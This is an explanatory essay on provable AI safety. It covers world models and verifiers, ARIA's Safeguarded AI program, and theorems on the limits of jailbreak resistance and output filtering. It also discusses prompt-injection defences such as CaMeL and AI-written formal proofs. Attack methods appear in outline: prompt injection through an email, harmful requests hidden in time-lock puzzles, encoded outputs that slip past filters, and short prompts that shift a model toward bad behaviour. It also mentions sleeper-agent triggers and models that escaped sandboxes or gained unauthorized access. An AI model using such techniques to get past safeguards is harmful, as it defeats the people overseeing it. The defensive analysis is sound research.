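The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one doesn't correspond to level 4 on another. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out all ordinary red-teaming. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model would establish only what happens inside a simulator that nobody can inspect.

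Let π be the AI system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and let m be the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1, ψ(π, m), such as the probability of a blackout. The verifier calculates this number, or a range that contains it, and the system passes if the result is within a permitted limit. Ideally, the public would help decide that limit. If nobody knows the probability of an event, the world model can include a set of possible probabilities, and the result must be within the limit for all of them.

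### An AI that balances an electricity grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. When supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops, and if it drops too far, people lose power. Suppose an AI adjusts power stations and batteries every ten seconds, and its owners want it to save money without causing a blackout. The numbers below are invented, and a real grid is far more complicated.

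The specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving that range on any day. In the world model, each action brings the frequency to a chosen point, and then changes in demand or weather disturb it. The chance that they move it by more than 0.2 hertz is at most one in ten billion at each step.

The AI is a neural network that nobody fully understands, so the owners add a check and a simple backup controller. The check accepts the AI's action only if it would bring the frequency within 0.2 hertz of 50 before the next disturbance. If it wouldn't, the backup controller takes over and halves the current deviation. The proof then has three steps:

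1. Suppose the frequency is now at most 0.4 hertz from 50.
2. If the check accepts the AI's action, the deviation falls to 0.2 hertz or less. If the backup takes over, it halves the deviation, which also leaves 0.2 hertz or less.
3. The disturbance adds at most 0.2 hertz, so the deviation is again at most 0.4.

If the frequency begins the day within 0.4 hertz, it therefore stays within that range unless a larger disturbance occurs. A day has 8,640 ten-second steps, so the chance of a larger disturbance that day is at most 8,640 divided by ten billion, or about 0.86 in a million, which meets the system's specification.

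This proof doesn't depend on the AI's weights, so it would still hold if the owners replaced the AI with a newer one, which is a large advantage over proofs about a particular network. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to understand the AI, as long as the verifier can establish that what it does is safe.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research program, describes the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup. She warns that finding an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a real grid stable may not be feasible. She proposes instead to train another network to find a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the grid will stay stable. One kind, a Lyapunov function, is a quantity like the energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. If it keeps falling, the system must be settling down. Finding such a function can be very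 hard, but checking one is much easier, so people could let an untrusted AI search for it.

### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the engineers forgot that a large power station can fail suddenly, causing a disturbance of up to 0.3 hertz. If the frequency is already 0.4 hertz away from 50, two such disturbances in a row could push it to 0.5 and then 0.55 hertz away, outside the permitted range. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would assume smaller disturbances than the real grid can have. It also assumes that the sensors measure the frequency correctly and that the backup controller works.

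Now suppose the engineers think there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that their world model omits something important, such as an attacker who sends false sensor readings. If they assume that any such omission leads to a blackout, the limit on the probability of harm becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.010001

The total is about one in a hundred, ten thousand times the limit in the proof. Improving that limit from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce the total by about 0.01%, while halving the chance of an omission would almost halve it. If only one omission in ten led to a blackout, the total would still be about one in a thousand.

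The figure of one in a hundred can't come from the same proof, because the proof assumes that the world model is correct. The engineers have to estimate the figure from experience, experiments and judgment. A guarantee about the real world therefore still depends partly on the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000, the grid's guarantee would be about 96% for an hour but only 42% for a day. They therefore suggest certifying a system for a limited time, after which it switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also propose monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. These measures work best when signs of an error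 appear before it does harm.

They have three replies to critics who think the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee accordingly.
- An AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to endanger humanity, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too.
- Every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

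The last reply is strong, since testers also make assumptions and often leave them unstated. The second is weaker because a dangerous AI would only have to predict enough to make one plan work, while a verifier has to cover every relevant effect of every action it allows. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

### "Do not help anyone build a weapon"

This rule sounds as simple as the one about frequency, but each of the three parts runs into trouble.

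The specification has to define "weapon" and "help". A kitchen knife can be a weapon, and a school chemistry lesson helps a future bomb maker a little. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar rule, that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

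The paper tentatively defines an action as causing harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default for that situation, and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe that he would find elsewhere if it refused. He would build the bomb either way, so under this simplified definition the chatbot's answer caused no harm. A more elaborate account of causes might avoid this result, but someone would have to choose one and defend it. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

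Another option, level 4 on their scale, is to let a neural network decide what counts as help with a weapon. The proof would then limit how often that network flags an answer, not how often an answer helps someone build a weapon. A measure that usually tracks harm can also stop doing so once a system is trained to score well on that measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

The world model would have to describe what readers do with an answer, which depends on their intentions, skills, equipment and what they have learned elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model could instead list a range of things people might do, and the verifier could check them all. This works for the grid because the controller can still do its job while allowing for the worst disturbance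 of 0.2 hertz. But the chatbot's possible readers include a skilled terrorist who lacks only one fact. If the proof has to allow for him, the chatbot may have to refuse most questions about chemistry.

The verifier for the grid compares one number with a limit, but a verifier for the chatbot would have to account for all those readers, long conversations, and pieces of information that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Checking each answer would avoid verifying the whole language model, but the verifier still couldn't calculate anything definite until someone supplied the other two parts.

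Narrower rules are more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesizer can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. It might miss dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, but people can state the rule precisely and check that the machine follows it.

### Can a proof control a superintelligent AI?

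Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both worked on the 2024 paper, had made bolder claims the year before in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They argued that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They concluded that anyone who wanted an AGI that never lied, escaped or invented biological weapons should run only versions that provably obeyed those rules. Under their proposal, powerful computers would run only programs that came with the required proofs.

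Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a way of revealing tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems and prove each new level from the proofs below it. Where possible, they would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs that are easier to verify.

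A proof shows only that something is impossible in the world model. No AI can do the impossible, however intelligent it is, but a superintelligent AI might be very good at finding where the model differs from the world.

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that such proofs would not provide strong guarantees against the main AI threats in the near term. One of his objections was to the modeling they would require. To prove that a new virus was harmless, for example, he thought scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

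Even a perfect model needs data about starting conditions. Dickson pointed out that scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that physics can't establish whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a proof applied to the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesizer might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden change that the proof didn't cover, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. He concluded that people would have to keep inspecting the physical machines, which would make a proof less attractive, since one of its main benefits is that anyone can check it without trusting the person who supplied it. Ammann treats this as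 an open problem and suggests that methods from cryptography and supply-chain security may help.

Omohundro replied that nobody needed to simulate a human body, because a synthesizer could refuse any sequence that lacked a digital signature from an approved authority. Its hardware could erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. The proof would cover these safeguards, and experts would judge the sequences. He also pointed out that mathematicians can prove facts about the distant future without simulating it, for example that an ideal spring keeps the same total energy forever.

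Another participant in the discussion accused Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than the 2024 paper's proposal to block certain pathogens. This is only partly fair, because the paper contains both ideas. One of its longer examples is an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses was below a limit. Dickson's objection to that example is strong. Omohundro's lock avoids the objection, but a proof about the lock can't show that the authority was right to approve a sequence.

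Omohundro also argued that engineers build reliable bridges by following rules, without simulating every atom, and that a computer could check whether a design follows those rules. A critic answered that the rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever they left out. An AI trying to get a harmful design approved could do the same.

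Much of the disagreement is about what people want to protect. One participant thought programmers could plausibly prove that a program resists attacks, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The second proof would require a description of everything the program might affect. Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That is much more achievable than proving that an AGI will never invent a biological weapon, but it wouldn't stop the AGI from causing harm outside the protected infrastructure.

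### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI program has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and Dalrymple was the program's first director. Ammann writes that the program was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before allowing it.

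The program had three technical areas. The first would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, the second would develop AI that could use those tools, and the third would apply them to real problems. ARIA canceled the second in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon be available anyway. He was already leaning towards rejecting every team that applied. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the second area to the tools.

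ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects that would have applied the method to physical systems, though it let the first-round projects finish. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of using AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chat service. It said that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can't protect people from someone who has equally capable AI without a gatekeeper. Ammann adds that countries have become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers.

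The second version of the program's plan, published in May 2026, concentrates on what AI produces. Ammann wants large groups of AI agents to write software, hardware designs and control systems, together with proofs that they are correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Energy grids and medical devices remain possible later uses. The program is due to end in late 2027.

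These changes count against the hope that the guaranteed-safe framework would soon govern how companies release powerful AI, but they don't show that the framework is unworkable. ARIA didn't report that its researchers had tried to build adequate world models and failed, and it said its belief in the original vision was unchanged. By canceling the second round of physical projects, though, ARIA gave up some of the best chances to learn how well the method works on a real grid or factory. A verified firewall would be useful, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a specification for a chatbot.

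Ammann expects people's work to change as AI takes over the search for proofs. A small, trusted program can check the proofs, but people will still have to decide whether the specifications and assumptions are right. She wants tools that help them find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity projects had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify critical components and one for teams that attack those components to test them.

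## Is a guarantee for a chatbot mathematically impossible?

Nobody has yet written a specification of harm, or a world model, good enough to prove a chatbot safe. Some researchers argue that such a guarantee is mathematically impossible, but each theorem they rely on rules out only one way of making AI systems safe. How much each theorem matters in practice depends on whether its assumptions fit the chatbots people use.

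### Why no program can check every other program

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the best known of these results in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs do, such as whether they ever print a certain sentence. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

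The theorem follows from Alan Turing's earlier work on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. If such a solver existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read another program's code, use the solver to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and then do the opposite of what was predicted. If the contrary program were given its own code, the solver's prediction about it would therefore be wrong.

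Now suppose a checker could examine any program and determine whether it ever prints a recipe for nerve gas. To find out whether program A stops on some input, we could write a program B that does two things:

1. It runs A on that input without printing anything.
2. If A stops, it prints the recipe.

B prints the recipe only if A stops, so the checker's result for B would show whether A stops. No program can determine that in every case (this is the halting problem), so the checker can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the same argument for any behavioral property that some programs have and others lack.

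Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, as Dijkstra did with his division program. It also doesn't rule out a checker that approves only programs that come with a valid proof of safety and rejects all others, including safe programs for which nobody has found a proof.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude from Rice's theorem that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as people want. But they point out that developers could build models that do behave this way from a finite set of operations already proved sound. They also want a guarantee that the AI always finishes in a finite number of steps. This approach avoids Rice's theorem, though someone would still have to define a function that judges whether behavior fits human values, which Melo and colleagues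 treat as a separate problem.

### Why a chatbot is a finite function

Rice's theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real chatbot has a maximum context length, which limits how much text it can take into account, and it stores each number with a fixed number of digits. If the developer fixes the random numbers the chatbot uses to choose words, the same prompt always produces the same answer. The chatbot is then a finite function, equivalent to a huge table with one answer for each possible prompt. A computer could in principle check every entry against a definition of harm.

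In practice, the table is far too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context length of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ prompts of the maximum length.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about transformers that classify text. No procedure can determine, for every such network, whether some input would make it produce a given result. A procedure does exist if the input has a maximum length or the network calculates with a fixed number of digits, but it may take too long to be useful.

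A proof doesn't have to check every entry in the table, just as Dijkstra didn't have to try every pair of numbers. So the size of the table doesn't show that a proof is impossible, though nobody knows how to find a short one for a large chatbot.

Chatbots that write software create a related problem, because a filter may have to judge what their programs would do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers with limited memory. But they point to computer viruses as evidence that determining what a program does is still hard, especially when its author is trying to hide it.

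### When training makes bad behavior rare

Safety training usually makes harmful answers rarer without removing the model's ability to give them. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that such training can't protect a model from every prompt.

They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Before anyone enters a prompt, the bad component has a weight of α, which safety training makes very small. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

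new odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × (probability of the prompt under the bad component)/(probability under the good one)

Text that is much more typical of the bad component therefore increases its weight. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain different enough for each added sentence of such text to multiply the odds by at least e^β on average. They score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. They then prove that if α is above zero, some prompt lowers the whole model's average score to less than γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The length they guarantee to be enough, in sentences, is:

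(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Experiments with Meta's Llama models gave rough estimates of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If ln(1/α) is 20, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion. If β is 5, each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148, so four sentences make the two components about equally likely. With an ε of 0.01, the formula gives 5.2, so six sentences are enough. Making the bad behavior a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

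Two common precautions have limited effect in this theory. Placing instructions before the conversation means an attacker needs a longer prompt, roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about 1.4 more sentences when β is 5.

In a test on a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the researchers estimated that about three sentences would be enough, close to what they observed. But they tested whether the model would make disagreeable statements, which is weak evidence of whether it would help someone make nerve gas.

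The theorem also requires more than a small chance of a harmful answer. The model must contain a component that keeps behaving badly after every prompt and stays distinct from the good component. Nobody has extracted such components from a chatbot. Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained model as a stand-in for the bad component, and left for future work the question of how well the mixture describes real models. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt or the answer.

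The theorem still applies to a model trained to refuse more often if the training only makes α smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training might even make the remaining bad behavior easier to trigger. The estimated β was about five times higher in a safety-trained model than in one without that training, and a higher β means a shorter prompt is enough. The theorem doesn't apply if the developer removes the bad behavior completely, perhaps by keeping the model from ever learning the relevant chemistry. Limiting prompt length could also work in theory, but by these estimates the limit would have to be only a few sentences, too short for many ordinary uses.

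### Filters that read only the answer

A developer that can't remove an ability through training can try to block harmful answers. Glukhov and colleagues argue that a filter that reads only the answer can't do this reliably, even when answers have a maximum length.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter must forbid a coded version of a harmful text if the user can decode it. For any harmless sentence and any harmful text, some reversible code turns the harmful text into the harmless sentence. The filter has no information about which codes the user knows, so it can't rule out that the sentence is an encoded harmful text. It must therefore forbid every answer or allow every answer.

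This proof unrealistically treats every possible code as a serious threat. A code that turned a long recipe into "Good morning" would have to contain the recipe, so anyone who knew the code would already have the recipe. More practical codes usually produce text that looks like nonsense. A filter could block such text, but it would also block some legitimate work by programmers. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models may not carry out a user's code accurately, but this was a bigger obstacle in 2023 than it is now.

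Their theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the question together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Spelda and Stritecky cite the paper as showing that filtering is formally undecidable, but that claim is too strong given these limits.

A much more limited chatbot can avoid this result. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a developer could approve a small set of templates for requests and answers and check every combination in advance. The chatbot would then work like a large lookup table and be much less useful. In theory, limiting only the answers would not be enough, because a chatbot that could say just yes or no might still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. But a 2,000-character text would take about 16,000 answers, and a developer monitoring the account would have a good chance of noticing.

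### Filters that run faster than the model

Developers usually want a filter to need far less computing power than the chatbot it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that for some models, no such filter can reliably recognize harmful prompts.

Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, so a puzzle that requires a billion squarings may take its maker only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so using more computers wouldn't help.

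Ball and colleagues imagine an innocent-looking prompt that hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then obeys the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, and under the cryptographic assumption it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The filter's developer may test prompts on the model beforehand, but the filter can't use the model's weights or internal calculations.

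The difference in speed between filter and chatbot is realistic, since Anthropic's latest filters need far less computing power than its chatbot. The model in the proof is much less realistic, because the researchers designed it to look for hidden puzzles and obey whatever it found inside, behavior they call "contrived". Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a method that works for every model, so a fast filter might still work well for a particular chatbot.

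Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw, once considered a theoretical curiosity, in programs on the Ethereum network. The Sleeper Agents experiment gives a more direct reason for concern, since it showed that people can train a language model to respond to a hidden trigger. A company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust has more reason to take the theorem seriously than one that trained its own.

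The theorem doesn't cover a filter that rejects every prompt, which Ball and colleagues exclude as trivial. It also doesn't cover a service that accepts only a short list of questions, because the proof needs a wide variety of harmless prompts in which to hide the message. A developer who wants a general chatbot could use a filter as powerful as the model, or one that reads the model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's probe does, but the theorem doesn't show that either would succeed.

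Another of their theorems covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, including those that run longer than the model. It assumes that recognizing the harm would take an enormous amount of computation. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harmful answers are easy to recognize, a filter for them is easy to build. A chemist can recognize a working recipe for nerve gas, so the theorem is more relevant to harms that are hard to foresee. Their example of such a harm is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers.

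### Can a finite set of guardrails stop every attack?

The broadest claim comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2026, NIST announced that his proof showed there was "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails here include trained refusals, filters and other safeguards.

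Vassilev adapts the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain kind leaves some true statements unproved. Adding one of those statements as a new rule still leaves others unproved.

In Vassilev's version, a policy determines which prompts to block, and a checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". The argument, which follows a 1974 paper by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, has four steps:

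1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
2. Suppose someone writes a search program that goes through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts such a statement about some prompt x, and then outputs x.
3. The search program contains fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
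4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, and the statement the checker had just accepted would be false. So the checker can never accept any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow from his proof. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt x, not whether x is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would output it. Vassilev even takes x from a set he defines as the prompts that the policy blocks.

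A filter that rejects every prompt would let no harmful prompt through, even though its checker still couldn't verify the statements about program length. The same is true of a service that answers only ten approved questions. The proof therefore doesn't establish that every set of guardrails has a jailbreak. Showing this for useful, general chatbots would require a further argument.

Vassilev also gives a version of the argument for real chatbots, whose prompts have a maximum length, but this version has another problem. A program can output any prompt by containing its text. If the limit is a million tokens, the longest prompt is about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits, by his estimate of four characters per token. So if n is much larger than 32 million, the statement is false for every prompt the chatbot can accept. But the search program has to contain the checker, and a filter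 with a billion 16-bit weights is 16 billion bits long. Unless someone could compress that filter about 500-fold, the search program would be too long to produce the contradiction. The argument could still work for a much smaller checker.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on this proof. According to NIST, he recommends that red teams constantly look for new jailbreaks, that developers keep updating their guardrails, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a jailbreak, and that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

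The best support for this advice is the record of attacks on real defenses, including the adaptive attacks that defeated most of the 12 defenses Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. Making attacks more expensive should stop many criminals who want to make money, but it is less likely to stop a government with a large budget.

If Vassilev's broader conclusion were correct, its most direct implication would be that developers can never finish repairing a chatbot. A developer that adds a rule after each successful attack still has a finite set of rules, so another attack would always be possible. Vassilev accepts this and tells developers that they can't patch a language model once "and then expect to be OK forever".

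## Which parts of a deployed AI system can be proved correct now?

A large language model only produces text. Another program has to read that text and carry out the action before an assistant can send an email, open a file or pay a bill, and that program can block it. Unlike the model, this program can be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, and its rules can be about addresses and amounts of money rather than harm. Developers can therefore assume that the model might produce any text, and still prove limits on what the assistant can read, send or change. The check on the AI in the power grid example worked the same way.

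### An email that contains instructions

Suppose Anna has an assistant that can read her mailbox and her company's files and can send email. An attacker sends her an email with text telling the assistant to send him the company's salary list. This is a prompt injection, text planted in material an AI system will read in the hope that the system will treat it as an instruction. The assistant may obey, because only its training makes it treat Anna's request differently from the attacker's email.

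Anna's company could train the assistant to ignore such text, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that this gives no formal guarantee and that adaptive attacks still get through. Instead, the company puts a small program, which we can call a gate, between the assistant and the mail server. The gate has a list of approved addresses and keeps a label for each session, which starts as "clean". It follows two rules:

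1. When the assistant opens a file marked private, the label changes to "private" and stays that way until the session ends.
2. While the label is "private", the gate sends messages only to approved addresses.

The gate ignores the wording of the messages, so the assistant can't get the salaries past it by translating or encoding them.

If the gate sent a message to an unapproved address, rule 2 implies that the label was "clean" at the time. Rule 1 then implies that the assistant had not yet opened a private file in that session, so it wrote the message without having seen one. This proof holds for every email an attacker could write and every possible model, including one that is trying to leak the list.

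The guarantee is that no message the gate sends to an unapproved address contains information that the assistant got from a file marked private. It holds under these assumptions:

- The gate is the assistant's only way to send anything out. If the assistant could also open web pages, it could put the salaries into the web address it requested.
- Someone has marked the right files as private.
- Neither the assistant nor the attacker can change the labels or the list of approved addresses.
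- The assistant starts each session without any memory of private files.
- The gate's code follows the two rules, and the computer runs the code correctly.

The assistant could still send the salary list to the wrong person at an approved address. The rules are also inconvenient. Once the assistant has opened the list, it can't reply to a new customer in the same session, even about something unrelated.

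### How CaMeL labels each piece of data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, reduces this inconvenience by labeling each piece of data separately. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, explains the design. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send the salary list to the accountant whose address is in Ben's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model, which sees Anna's request but not the email, writes a short program: find Ben's latest email, get the address from it, open the salary list and send it to that address.
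2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the interpreter needs the address, it gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model. This model can't use any tools and only returns a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each action, it checks those labels against the company's policies.

An attacker who gets text into Ben's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The programmer Simon Willison proposed separating the models this way in 2023, but the separation isn't enough by itself. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return his own address, and the unchanged program would then send him the salary list. In CaMeL, the salary list has a label recording who may read it, so the interpreter blocks the message.

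*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents, with little loss in task performance. The few that got through don't necessarily contradict the guarantee, which covers only what the policies forbid. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still influence what the summary contains.

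The design makes some tasks harder. If Anna writes "do whatever Ben asks in his email", the planning model can't write the program, because the steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The paper applies CaMeL to groups of agents, where text planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. Each agent treats whatever its tools return as untrusted.

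CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may stop a task halfway through. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the whole program before it runs. It uses temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events, such as "never send a file before its owner has approved it".

These guarantees apply to the design. If a programming mistake made the interpreter skip a check, the attacker could still get the salary list, so someone also has to prove that the code follows the design.

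### What it took to verify an operating system's kernel

The best-known proof of this kind is about seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls what all the other programs on a computer can reach. The project took about 20 person-years and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code, so each person verified about 500 lines of code a year on average.

A verified kernel could support the assumption that Anna's assistant has no way out except through the gate. OpenAI's long-running model escaped through a weakness in its restricted environment, and a proof about that environment's code might have ruled the weakness out. But a proof would probably not have prevented Anthropic's three cases of unauthorized access. A configuration mistake had given those models internet access, and correct software can still let a model out if it is configured wrongly.

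Few companies would verify code at two lines a day unless they had to. AI systems that write proofs are now making verification much cheaper.

### The proof about Signal

Kohli and Chaudhuri (November 2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agent system, AlphaProof Code, had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal "down to machine instructions". WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol.

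Most earlier proofs about such protocols covered only the design. DeepMind's agents worked on the compiled program, the version a processor runs, so the proof also covers mistakes by the programmers and by the software that translated their code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the program was a small test program linked to Signal's code library, not the app on people's phones. The work covered how two people set up a conversation and exchange messages, but not how the software generates their keys.

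DeepMind's team examined whether an attacker could read or forge messages, and what would happen if the attacker stole a user's keys. Signal defines forward secrecy as protection for messages sent before such a theft, and post-compromise security as protection for messages sent after it. Post-compromise security can't help while the attacker still has access to the phone.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million show that the machine instructions carry out the protocol. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to take on trust. These lines define "secure" and describe what each processor instruction does.

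The proof also depends on assumptions about cryptography. Libnanews notes that it represents the low-level cryptographic components only as contracts, which state what each component is supposed to do. The main results apply to attackers with ordinary computers. Against a future quantum computer, DeepMind proved only that the exchange that starts a conversation stays secret, using a simplified, symbolic model of the cryptography.

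A proof can be valid but worthless if its specification is so weak that a faulty program would pass. To check for this, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version broke a security requirement. This is good evidence that the specification isn't trivial, though a test with two known bugs can't show that it would catch every serious one. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they analyzed.

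The work took four weeks. DeepMind, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), says that human experts reviewed every specification and that the agents marked about 1% of the code for people to recheck. It also claims that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely used protocol like this before, by any method. Whether that is true depends on how much of the implementation has to be covered, because Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, had already described formal analysis of both the design and the implementation of a new part of Signal's protocol. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, citing Wired, reports that such earlier work gave DeepMind a head start and that the company hasn't disclosed what the project cost.

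### Why people still have to decide what to prove

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof does little damage. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a related DeepMind system in which a language model writes a step, Lean checks it, and any error message goes into the next attempt. The model can fail thousands of times as long as it succeeds once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written Lean's small proof-checking component in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

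Other projects report similar savings:

- Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a proof about part of the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI. The estimate without AI was five to six months.
- Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used AI to build a new proof for a cryptographic library. The original proof had taken three people five months.
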